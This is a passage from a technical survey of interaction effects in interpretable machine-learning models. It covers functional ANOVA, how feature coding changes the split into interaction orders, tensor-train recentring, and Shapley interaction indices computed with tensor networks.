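10x₁ + 10x₂ + 20(x₃ − 0.3)(x₃ − 0.6) + 20x₄ + 5x₅ + 10 sin(πx₁x₂)

The third term involves only one feature, although it looks like an interaction, so the only interacting pair is x₁ and x₂. Six of the 15 possible components are therefore real. Park and colleagues ranked the components of each trained model by size and used the AUC to measure how well the ranking separated real components from absent ones.

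| | ANOVA-TPNN | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1: AUC of ranking | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.522 |
| Function 1: prediction error | 3.483 | 3.474 | 3.511 |
| Function 2: AUC of ranking | 0.943 | 0.311 | 0.481 |
| Function 2: prediction error | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Function 3: AUC of ranking | 0.956 | 0.381 | 0.477 |
| Function 3: prediction error | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

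On the third function, the neural basis model predicted best but ranked the components no better than chance. The neural additive model ranked them worse than chance, tending to make absent components larger than real ones. A likely reason is that a pair's component can absorb the effects of its two features without changing the output. Park and colleagues saw signs of this on California house prices, where some of the additive model's single-feature curves were flat.

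This is the clearest evidence that accurate predictions don't validate a model's list of interactions. However, the ranking only measures whether a component is present, not whether its curve has the right shape. The planted features were also independent of each other, which makes the components easier to separate than in most real data.

For real data, where the true components are unknown, Park and colleagues measured stability instead. They trained each model on ten random samples of each dataset and calculated how much each component varied across the samples. ANOVA-TPNN varied least on all nine datasets. On California house prices, it scored 0.035 (lower is more stable), while the other two models scored 0.071 and 0.075. Their prediction errors were all similar.

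Removing the zero-average condition from ANOVA-TPNN increased the variation by 30% to 155%. But imposing the condition on the other two models after training did not make them stable. Their latitude curves still scored 0.067 and 0.104, compared with 0.006 for ANOVA-TPNN. Part of the instability therefore comes from the flexible networks.

A stable component can still be misleading. Park and colleagues also used ANOVA-TPNN to classify people in photographs as male or female, based on attributes that an image network had estimated. In one trained model, having no beard and wearing lipstick both raised the score for "male". When they retrained it with a constraint that forced these and several other attributes to have the expected effect, accuracy went from 98.5% to 98.4%. The attributes overlap so much that others can presumably compensate when one has the wrong sign, so accuracy alone gives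 almost no reason to prefer the constrained model.

### Searching for higher orders

ANOVA-TPNN needs a list of components before training starts, which restricts it to low orders in practice, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bayesian-TPNN, which searches for its components during training. It starts with a few products and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as adding a feature to a product or creating a new product from an existing one's features plus one more. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with acceptance more likely if the new model fits the data better or has fewer, smaller products. The final prediction averages many of the models visited during the search.

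On three planted functions with 50 features, its rankings of single features and pairs had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.70 to 1.00 for ANOVA-TPNN. Its AUCs for triples, which the other models could not rank, were 0.74, 0.97 and 0.66.

The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because most triples never enter the model and so tie at a size of zero. A model that ranked a third of the real triples above all the absent ones and left out the rest would have an AUC of about 0.67. A reader could trust the triples at the top of such a model's list but could not conclude that a triple missing from the model is absent from the data.

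The search also depends on another trained model, either a neural network or a set of decision trees, and proposes features in proportion to their importance in that model. Park and colleagues found that this choice matters when there are many features. The search may therefore rarely try an interaction whose features have low importance in the other model.

The strongest evidence for higher orders comes from MADELON, a classification benchmark with 500 features. ANOVA-TPNN had an AUC of 0.59 with single features and 0.61 with 300 selected pairs added. Bayesian-TPNN reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 of a leading decision-tree method, and its largest component combined four features. The higher AUC and the four-feature component both suggest that higher orders help, but Bayesian-TPNN also chooses which of the 500 features to use, which could explain part of the gain. Refitting it with a maximum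 order of two would separate the two effects.

Park and colleagues also prove that every component Bayesian-TPNN estimates approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values can occur and that none is too rare. Digit images violate this assumption because their edges are blank.

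## Why the split into orders depends on how features are coded

The review model gives "I did not really like it" a score of −0.3, with contributions of 0.1, 1.7, −2.3 and 0.2 from orders zero to three. These contributions come from coding a present word as 1 and an absent word as 0. If we instead code an absent word as −1 and adjust the coefficients so that all eight possible reviews keep their scores, the contributions become 0.4, −0.225, −0.5 and 0.025.

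| Term | Coefficient, 0/1 coding | Coefficient, −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| like | 2.0 | 0.525 |
| not | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| really | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| like × not | −3.0 | −0.725 |
| like × really | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| not × really | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| like × not × really | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The single-word effects suggest a happy customer in the first coding but a complaint in the second. Both descriptions are correct, but they are based on different comparisons. In the first coding, the 2.0 for "like" is the effect of adding the word to a review that contains neither of the others. In the second, adding the word raises its feature by 2, so its order-one effect is 2 × 0.525 = 1.05. This is the average of +2.0, −1.0, +3.0 and +0.2, the effects of adding "like" to each of the four combinations of the other two words.

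### Equivalent formulas that disagree

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue that this freedom undermines the interpretation of models with main effects and interactions. A main effect is a part of the output that depends on only one feature. Their first example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. AND equals 1 when both features are 1, and OR equals 1 when at least one is. Because AND = x₁ + x₂ − OR, a model can represent the same function with either of two seemingly different interactions, an AND with no main effects or a negative OR with two main effects.

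Now let X equal +1 when the features differ and −1 when they match, which is a centred version of XOR. Then:

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25X

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25X

Written this way, AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign.

Their second example applies directly to sums of products. For any numbers α and β,

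a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

The usual form sets α and β to zero, which makes the coefficients unique but doesn't make the choice of zero meaningful. For example, in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction x₁x₂ accounts for a third of the output's variance. With α = β = −1, the same function becomes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no main effects, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

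The same thing happens at higher orders. The function x₁x₂x₃ looks like a pure three-way interaction. Suppose the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Writing each feature as ½ + u, where u is −½ or +½, gives

x₁x₂x₃ = ⅛ + ¼(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + ½(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

Each u has variance 1/4, and the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Order one has variance 3 × 1/16 × 1/4 = 3/64, order two has 3 × 1/4 × 1/16 = 3/64, and order three has 1/64. Orders one, two and three therefore account for 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the variance. With ten features instead of three, the ten-way term accounts for only 1/1,023.

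This affects how to interpret planted tests. Novikov and colleagues used features of −1 and +1, which are already centred, so low-order models had nothing to learn from their six-feature products. If the features had been 0 and 1, single features would have accounted for 6/63 of each product's variance, and a linear model would have done better than guessing.

### What a shift leaves unchanged

If we subtract a number m_k from each feature x_k, the new coefficient for a set of features S is a sum over every term that contains all of S. Each term contributes its old coefficient multiplied by the m_k of its other features. For "like", with every m_k equal to 0.5, the new coefficient is 2.0 + 0.5 × (−3.0) + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.05, the same average effect as before.

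Shifting a feature changes a term's coefficient only by adding amounts from larger terms that contain that term. A coefficient therefore stays the same if no larger term contains its term, which is always true for terms of the highest order. *Lost in translation* (Martini, Rosales and colleagues, 2018) proves the corresponding result for the highest-degree terms of any polynomial. Rescaling a feature multiplies the coefficient of each term that includes it by a nonzero constant, so it can't create or remove a term.

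The highest order in a model is therefore a property of the function. A network limited to products of at most eight pixels contains no nine-way interaction, however one codes the pixels. The lowest order, however, depends on the coding. When Convy and Whaley trained networks on products of exactly nine pixels, the restriction held only for their coding, because adding a constant to the pixel values would introduce terms of every order below nine.

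In Volterra models, shifting a feature also moves terms between degrees. Hao and Zhang (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, discuss a function that contains (x₁ − 0.5)². Its linear coefficient is −1 when the function is written in terms of x₁, 0 in terms of x₁ − 0.5, and +1 in terms of x₁ − 1. An analyst could therefore report a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect from the same function.

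They propose calling a feature important if its own coefficient or any coefficient of a term containing it is nonzero. Shifting or rescaling the features doesn't change which ones are important under this definition. For models with single features and pairs, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection*, likewise note that the set of interacting pairs and the set of important features don't depend on the coding. The coding can still change how much each order contributes.

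The distinction matters for methods that first select features with linear effects and then look for interactions among them. In Hao and Zhang's example, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it has no correlation with the output. The first stage doesn't select it even with unlimited data, so the second stage doesn't test its interactions.

### When coding changes the predictions

So far, the predictions have stayed the same. But many methods penalize large coefficients to reduce overfitting, and then the coding can also change the fitted function.

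Martini and colleagues illustrate this with five individuals and two genetic markers, with each marker coded as 0, 1 or 2 copies of a gene variant. They fitted a model with a constant, both markers and their product, first with the original coding and then with each marker's average subtracted. The penalties apply to the squared coefficients but not to the constant.

| Method | Coding | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Product | Prediction for first individual |
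|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | original | −0.97 | 1.88 | −1.14 | −0.91 |
| No penalty | centred | −2.11 | 0.06 | −1.14 | −0.91 |
| Penalty on markers and product | original | −0.89 | 0.71 | −0.48 | −0.46 |
| Penalty on markers and product | centred | −1.15 | 0.09 | −0.57 | −0.27 |
| Penalty on product only | original | −1.54 | 1.03 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| Penalty on product only | centred | −2.11 | 0.11 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

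Without a penalty, centring changes the markers' coefficients but not the product's coefficient or the predictions. Penalising every term makes the product's coefficient and the predictions depend on the coding, because the same function has smaller coefficients in one coding than in the other. Penalising only the highest-degree terms avoids this, because shifting the markers doesn't change those terms' coefficients.

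Leaving out lower-order terms causes the same problem even when the model is fitted without a penalty. When Martini and colleagues removed marker 2's own term but kept the product, the product's coefficient changed from −0.012 in the original coding to −1.162 after centring, because the model no longer had a term that could compensate for the shift.

Penalising each order's contribution could discourage tensor networks from learning huge terms that cancel. But this penalty would also depend on the coding, favouring functions that look simple relative to the chosen zero points.

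### Functional ANOVA

Lengerich and colleagues answer their own objection with functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which represents a function as a sum of components, one for each set of features. Each component contains only the variation that no smaller set can account for. They call the components with two or more features pure interactions.

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the method for independent features in 1948. The constant is the average output. The component for x₁ is the average output given x₁, minus the constant. The component for x₁ and x₂ is the average output given both, minus their two single-feature components and the constant. Components for larger sets are defined the same way.

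For a multilinear model with independent features, averaging over a feature replaces it with its mean. The components are therefore the terms we get by rewriting the model using each feature minus its mean, as we did for x₁x₂x₃. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that if each feature is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, this decomposition is the standard Fourier expansion.

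The components up to order j add up to the best approximation of the model, in mean squared error, by a function whose interactions involve at most j features. The shares of the higher orders therefore add up to the fraction of the variance that this approximation leaves unexplained. For x₁x₂x₃ with fair features, the best approximation using interactions of at most two features leaves 1/7 of the variance unexplained.

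The shares also depend on the data. The table shows how they change for x₁x₂x₃ when the features are independent but not fair.

| Probability that each feature is 1 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

If the features are usually 1, then when the product is 0, usually only one feature is 0, so a sum of main effects predicts the product well. If the features are usually 0, no single feature reveals much about the product. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects only make sense together with a data distribution, and that the true distribution is the right one to use. The shares measure how well a simpler model could replace this one for a particular population. They don't describe how the model computes its output, since it multiplies three features in every row of the table.

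In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, orders one to three account for 97% of the variance in the ideal rule for combining groups of training examples, if each group is included independently half the time. The higher orders look essential because the rule has contributions up to order six, but these largely cancel. A cubic polynomial could therefore predict the ideal rule with an error of 0.03, far below the 0.342 they measured for their cubic. Much of the measured error may have come from fitting 2,325 coefficients to 1,024 measurements.

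Functional ANOVA doesn't specify how to code the output. Lengerich and colleagues point out that x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. Likewise, a classifier's raw score can have different interactions from the probability computed from it.

### Purifying a trained model

Lengerich and colleagues also provide an algorithm that computes the decomposition for models with piecewise constant outputs, such as decision trees. It stores each interaction as a table of values. For a pair of features, the algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds the average to the main effect of the row's feature. It then does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero.

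The table for AND, with rows for x₁ and columns for x₂, is [0 0; 0 1]. The row averages are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves [0 0; −0.5 0.5]. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting them leaves [0.25 −0.25; −0.25 0.25], which is the −0.25X term in the formula for AND. The algorithm works from the highest order down because purifying a triple changes its pairs, and purifying a pair changes its main effects.

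The averages are weighted by how often each combination of values occurs. If the weights are equal, one pass is enough. Lengerich and colleagues prove that with unequal weights, the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This disappeared after purification moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects. On hospital records, the curve relating blood urea nitrogen to the risk of death had a different shape when the averages were weighted by the observed data than when all combinations of feature values were treated as equally common.

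Purification can also change the conclusions of an experiment. Lengerich and colleagues revisited a study of whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genes. The study generated its "interaction only" data from x₁x₂ and its "synergistic" data from x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification with equal weights, both have interactions of the same size, but the main effects are 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The study therefore compared weaker and stronger main effects, and neither dataset contained an interaction alone.

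The tables become too large at higher orders. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) uses the algorithm to interpret shallow trees. It stops at three-feature interactions because purifying interactions of four or more features is difficult and sometimes impossible in practice.

### Recentring a tensor train

A tensor train avoids this problem if its features are independent. Let μ_k be the mean of feature k. The matrix that each feature contributes to the prediction can be written in two ways:

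A_k = G_k[0] + x_kG_k[1] = (G_k[0] + μ_kG_k[1]) + (x_k − μ_k)G_k[1]

We can replace G_k[0] with G_k[0] + μ_kG_k[1] and x_k with x_k − μ_k without changing any A_k, so the predictions stay the same. The matrices also stay the same size, so the bond dimension doesn't change. The train now generates all 2^d coefficients of the centred model at once.

This derivation is a special case of a result that Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola proved in *Sobol Tensor Trains for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2017). They extract any component of a tensor train with independent features by replacing each core with its average if the feature is absent from the component, and with the core minus its average if the feature is present. For the map [1, x], these replacements are G_k[0] + μ_kG_k[1] and (x_k − μ_k)G_k[1].

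In the train for "like" and "not", with both means equal to 0.5, the changes are:

- G₁[0] changes from [1 0] to [1 0.5]
- G₂[0] changes from [0.1; 2.0] to [−0.15; 0.5]

The constant is now [1 0.5] × [−0.15; 0.5] = 0.1, which is the average score of the four possible reviews and happens to equal the old constant. The coefficients of "like", "not" and the pair are 0.5, −2.0 and −3.0. For "I did not like it", orders one and two now contribute −0.75 each, compared with 1.5 and −3.0 before. Over all four reviews, order one accounts for 65% of the variance and order two for 35%.

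To get these shares for a long train, a program can keep a matrix V_j for each order j. When it reaches feature k, it updates them all by

new V_j = C_kᵀ V_j C_k + σ_k² G_k[1]ᵀ V_{j−1} G_k[1]

Here C_k is the recentred matrix G_k[0] + μ_kG_k[1], σ_k² is the variance of feature k, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The program starts with V₀ = 1 and the other matrices at zero. After the last feature, each V_j with j ≥ 1 is a single number, the variance due to order j. With 64 features and a bond dimension of 20, this takes roughly 67 million multiplications per output, which is trivial for a modern computer, and it is done only once rather than for every image.

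*Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis* calls these shares the dimension distribution and their average order the mean dimension. For x₁x₂x₃ with fair features, the mean dimension is 12/7, or about 1.7. One of the paper's tests used a product of 20 factors, each depending on one feature. This function needs a bond dimension of only 1, but its mean dimension is about 5, so a small bond dimension doesn't imply low orders. Building the tensor train and computing all the measures took 3.8 seconds.

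### Correlated features

When features are correlated, subtracting their means no longer isolates the pure interactions. For example, the product x₁x₂ of two standard normal features is a pure interaction if they are independent, but if they are almost always equal, it is nearly x₁², a curve in one feature. At a correlation of ρ, the pure interaction accounts for only ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))² of the product's variance, which is 36% at ρ = 0.5 and 5% at ρ = 0.8. The rest comes from terms in x₁² and x₂². A tensor train with the map [1, x] does not contain these terms, so the tensor train's purified form is no longer multilinear.

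When features are correlated, Hoeffding's formula can create interactions where none exist. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) uses a linear function of two correlated normal features as an example. For x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives main effects of 1.8x₁ and 1.8x₂, and an "interaction" of −0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂. The average squares of these components add up to 8.8, but the variance of the function is 3.6.

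A generalised version of functional ANOVA avoids this error by requiring each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. It splits x₁ + x₂ into x₁ and x₂, with no interaction. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) gives conditions under which the decomposition exists and is unique. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) assume that the features' joint probability density is bounded and never falls below some positive minimum, so every combination of values can occur. They construct the components from products of polynomials, divided by the joint density of the features in each set. High orders are hard to compute this way because a ten-pixel component requires the joint density of ten pixels.

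Even when the components are unique, their variances may not add up to the variance of the function. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that all the component spaces are uncorrelated with one another only if the features are independent. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and x₁ equals x₂x₃ 90% of the time and −x₂x₃ otherwise. The function x₁ − x₂x₃ has a pure order-one component, x₁, and a pure order-two component, −x₂x₃, each with a variance of 1. Because x₁ and x₂x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the two components partly cancel, which centring was supposed to prevent, and the variance of the whole function is only 0.4.

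If x₁ always equals x₂x₃, the split is not even unique, because the same function has order one when written as x₁ and order two when written as x₂x₃. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) allow such cases in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. Their method decomposes any function of categorical features, including a classifier trained on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits. But they note that the decomposition may not be unique if some combinations of feature values never occur, and they prefer decompositions with low orders.

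Image data leave a lot of room for this choice. A function's values on 60,000 training images are 60,000 numbers, while an 8×8 image has 679,121 products of up to four pixels, including the constant. Unless most of those products are redundant on the data, some formula of order four reproduces any network's outputs on every training image. Showing that a network uses orders above four then requires examining how it behaves on other inputs.

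### What the pixel profiles measured

Convy and Whaley code pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, so zero is medium grey and the constant term in their profiles is the network's output for a uniformly grey image. The order-one part adds up the effects of changing each pixel of that image alone, and the higher orders correct for changing several together. A uniformly grey image looks nothing like the digits and clothes in the training data, so the profiles describe how the output changes between an image unlike that data and one that resembles it.

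The sizes of the contributions, the order at which they peak and the order at which accuracy levels off all depend on this choice of zero. They could look quite different if one subtracted each pixel's average. The earlier example, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x₂₀), had contributions in the hundreds when every feature was 0.5. If 0.5 is also the average of each feature, then after recentring, the constant is about 0.000001 and every other order contributes zero at that input.

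Recentring would also remove the misleading terms that blank pixels allow. If x₁ is −0.5 in every image, then x₁ minus its average is always zero, and so is every product that contains it. The earlier function x₃ + 1000(x₃ + 2x₁x₃) therefore reduces to x₃ by itself. Recentring a trained ring needs only the average of each pixel, so one could test how much of the cancellation in the clothing networks comes from the coding. (The recentred profile still wouldn't be a functional ANOVA, because the pixels are not independent.)

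Recentring would not deal with pixels that vary together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, coded as ±½, always match and are black half the time. Their averages are zero, so recentring changes nothing, and 4x₁x₂ always equals 1. A network could contain 1000(4x₁x₂ − 1)x₃ without affecting its predictions, but its profile would show −1000x₃ at order one and 4000x₁x₂x₃, which always equals 1000x₃, at order three.

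One way to avoid the split is to measure how closely functions in which at most j features interact can approximate a model on a given data distribution. The smallest possible error doesn't depend on how the features are coded, and measuring it requires no rule for dividing the output among orders. Convy and Whaley's networks with a maximum order come close to measuring this error, but they were trained to predict the labels. Training them to imitate the full network's outputs instead would estimate how much of that network's behaviour on real images requires high orders.

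## Shapley interaction indices as a second measure of order

Game theory offers a way to measure interactions without looking inside a model. The method removes features from an input in every combination and compares the outputs, so it works on any network, including those with no list of products. If the model is multilinear and removing a feature means setting it to zero, the method returns the model's own terms.

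### Two words, four outputs

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output for one input. Take the review model with only "like" and "not", and the review "I did not like it". Setting absent words to 0 gives four outputs:

- Neither word: 0.1
- "like" alone: 2.1
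- "not" alone: −0.4
- Both words: −1.4

Adding "like" first raises the output by 2.0, but adding it after "not" lowers the output by 1.0. The Shapley value of "like" is the average of these two changes, 0.5. The same calculation gives −2.0 for "not". The two Shapley values sum to −1.5, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither.

The interaction between the words is the amount by which "not" changes the effect of "like", which is −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0. This is also the model's coefficient for the pair. For larger sets, the corresponding quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi:

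D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula removes everything that smaller sets already explain.

Setting a feature to zero makes every product that contains it zero. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* points out that v(T) is then the sum of the terms whose features all belong to T. Subtracting the contributions of the proper subsets of S from v(S) leaves a single term, so the dividend D(S) is the coefficient for S times the product of the features in S. Adding up the dividends of all sets of size j gives the contribution of order j, which is also what Convy and Whaley's procedure computes.

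The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set. Harsanyi proved this result, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves it again. In "I did not really like it", the word "like" gets all of its own 2.0, half of the −3.0 and half of the 1.0 from its two pairs, and a third of the 0.2 from the triple, for a total of 1.07. The Shapley value therefore mixes the orders, and a reader cannot recover each order's contribution from the 1.07 alone.

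Indices for pairs also have to distribute the triple's term, and they differ in how they do it. The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction over contexts with different numbers of other features present. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) studies the Shapley–Taylor index, which leaves lower-order terms unchanged and splits each larger term equally among its subsets of the highest order reported. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies the Faithful Shapley index, which comes from the best approximation of the outputs by a polynomial of limited order, under a particular weighting of the subsets. The table applies all three indices to the three-word review, with the highest order set to two for Shapley–Taylor and Faithful Shapley.

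| | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor | Faithful Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 2.0 | 1.07 | 2.0 | 1.97 |
| like × not | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.93 | −2.9 |
| like × really | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| not × really | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.23 | −0.2 |

The differences are small because the triple's term is only 0.2. In a network with large high-order terms, two analysts could report very different pair interactions just by choosing different indices.

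These indices also make the large cancelling contributions in earlier examples look less alarming. In (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x₂₀), with every feature equal to 0.5, order six contributes 606, but this is the sum of 38,760 dividends of 1/64 each. The Shapley value of each feature is only −0.05.

### Choosing what "absent" means

The baseline is the value that stands in for an absent feature, and zero is one possible choice. With a baseline of 0.5 for both words, the outputs for "I did not like it" are 0.1 with neither word present, 0.35 with "like", −0.9 with "not", and −1.4 with both. The dividends become 0.25, −1.0 and −0.75, which are the terms of the model after recentring both features at 0.5. The Shapley value of "like" falls from 0.5 to −0.125, so the word changes from supporting a favourable review to opposing one. Changing the baseline is equivalent to recoding the features, so it affects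 the split into orders in the same way.

Many studies average over data instead of using a fixed baseline. One convention draws the absent features from the data regardless of the present ones, and another draws them from examples that match the present ones. For a multilinear model with independent features, both are equivalent to using each feature's mean as its baseline. With correlated features, they can disagree about whether a feature matters. If the model's output is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁, the second convention gives x₂ half the credit, although the model never uses x₂.

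### Why a sum of products makes the indices cheap

With 64 features there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, so nobody can run a model on all of them. TN-SHAP, the method in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, avoids this by scaling features instead of removing them. Suppose "not" and "really" have only a fraction t of their usual values. The effect of adding "like" is then

2.0 + (−3.0 + 1.0)t + 0.2t²

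Each power of t collects the terms that combine "like" with that many other words. At t = 0, 0.5 and 1, the effect is 2.0, 1.05 and 0.2, and these three numbers are enough to recover the three coefficients. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, give the last step in its simplest form: divide the coefficient of tᵏ by k + 1 and add up the results. This gives 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.07 = 1.07, as before. (The step-by-step algorithm printed in the original TN-SHAP paper omits a rescaling that the paper's main formula includes. Followed literally, it gives 0.4.)

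With n features, computing one feature's Shapley value this way takes two runs of the model at each of n values of t. For 64 features, computing all the Shapley values takes about 8,200 runs. The interaction between a pair of features takes no more runs than a single feature's Shapley value, because in a tensor train, fixing the cores of both features at x_kG_k[1] gives their interaction directly from one run per value of t. In tests on artificial multilinear functions, computing interactions from a fitted tensor network took 3.5 milliseconds with 10 features and 19.7 milliseconds with 50. KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, took 18.7 milliseconds with 10 features and 447.3 milliseconds with 50.

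The shortcut depends on multilinearity. When all the features of a multilinear model are multiplied by t, its output equals its average output over random subsets that include each feature with probability t. A ReLU network's output when its features are halved has no such relationship to its outputs on subsets.

A compact tensor network doesn't guarantee that Shapley values can be computed quickly either. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that computing them for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm for this counting problem to exist. The proof turns such a formula into a tensor network of manageable size, so that the number of solutions can be calculated from the network's Shapley values.

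For tensor trains, the same calculation is easy. The weight of each subset in Shapley's formula depends only on its size, which can be counted feature by feature along the chain, much as in Convy and Whaley's degree index. Marzouk and colleagues use this to write the weights as a tensor train with a bond dimension of at most n². Combining that train with the model's train and another that describes the data gives a single train that contains the Shapley values for every input. Parallel processors can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. With enough processors, the time grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of features.

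Hasegawa and Okada extend both results to Shapley–Taylor interactions of any fixed order, which are easy to compute for tensor trains and #P-hard for general tensor networks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the model's representation, not from the index.

Marzouk and colleagues also apply their method to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Shapley values are hard to compute for these networks even with a single hidden layer. The difficulty comes from width, because if the number of units per layer is fixed, the network converts into a tensor train of manageable size, however many layers it has.

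Kim and Lee write the formula for Faithful Shapley interactions as a tensor train. They assume nothing about the model's structure, so their method needs the model's output on every subset of features. In tests with 8 to 20 features, it was up to 280 times faster than a direct calculation. With 20 features, it processed over a million outputs in under ten seconds. Each further feature doubles the number of outputs, so the method is still impractical for 64 features.

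### A tensor network as a stand-in

One could estimate an ordinary network's interactions by fitting a tensor network to its outputs and computing the interactions from this more convenient copy. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* tests this on a ReLU network that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, such as age and blood pressure. The copies are tree tensor networks with bond dimension 16, each fitted to the ReLU network's behaviour near particular patients. Running the ReLU network on all 1,024 subsets of the features gives exact interactions for comparison. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

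| Features given to the copy as | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [x, 1] | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| One learned curve and 1 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.141 |
| Four learned curves and 1 | 0.997 | 0.789 | 0.303 |
| Eight learned curves and 1 | 0.994 | 0.663 | 0.212 |

The plain tensor network reproduces the importance of single features almost perfectly but gets the triple interactions almost entirely wrong. Fitting errors explain part of this, because they can have a larger effect at higher orders. If the network is within ε of the original model on every subset, its Shapley values are within 2ε, its pair interactions within 4ε and its triple interactions within 8ε. The triple interactions are also tiny here, so a method can miss them and still have a low squared error. One sampling method scored a cosine of exactly zero for triples, apparently because it returned only zeros, but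 its average squared error was lower than that of TN-SHAP with a learned curve (0.000137 against 0.000184).

The reference values may also be part of the problem. Two sampling methods had budgets of 2,000 runs, enough to cover all 1,024 subsets, so they should have matched the exact interactions. They matched each other but not the reference, both scoring 0.992, 0.72 and 0.27 at orders one, two and three. Most likely, they filled in absent features differently from the reference. If so, the choice of baseline barely affects the values for single features but greatly changes those for triples, and the 0.12 reflects that choice as well as how well the tensor network fits.

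When the original was itself a tensor network, copies recovered all three orders. At bond dimension 3, the copy explained 96% of the variation in the Shapley values but only 74% in the triples. At bond dimension 5, it explained at least 99% of both. A copy that is too small therefore loses the higher orders first, while it still approximates the single-feature Shapley values well.

Heidari and Rabusseau improve the method for networks that make predictions about molecules. Their copy's input is which atoms are present, not the atoms' features, so the function it has to learn is exactly multilinear. They also connect its cores in the same pattern as the molecule's atoms. The copy reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 with as few as 50 runs of the original network, but this figure is for single atoms, and single features were already easy on the diabetes data.

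### Deep networks and the weak middle

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of measurements on ordinary networks, covering image networks, language networks such as BERT, and networks for three-dimensional shapes and tabular data. It reports strong low-order and high-order interactions and weak intermediate-order ones in all of them, a pattern that appears early in training and persists.

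They always measure the interaction between two features, and their "order" is the number of other features present, not the number of interacting features. A better name for it is context size. In the three-word review, "like" and "not" have an interaction of −3.0 at context size zero and −2.8 at context size one, where "really" is present.

*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows how a pair's interaction at context size m relates to interaction order. This interaction is a sum over q from 0 to m, where each term is the average dividend of sets containing the pair and q other features, multiplied by the number of ways to choose q features from m. In a model with only pair terms, each pair's interaction is therefore equally strong at every context size. Deng and colleagues would find "high-order" interactions in such a model, even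 though no three features interact.

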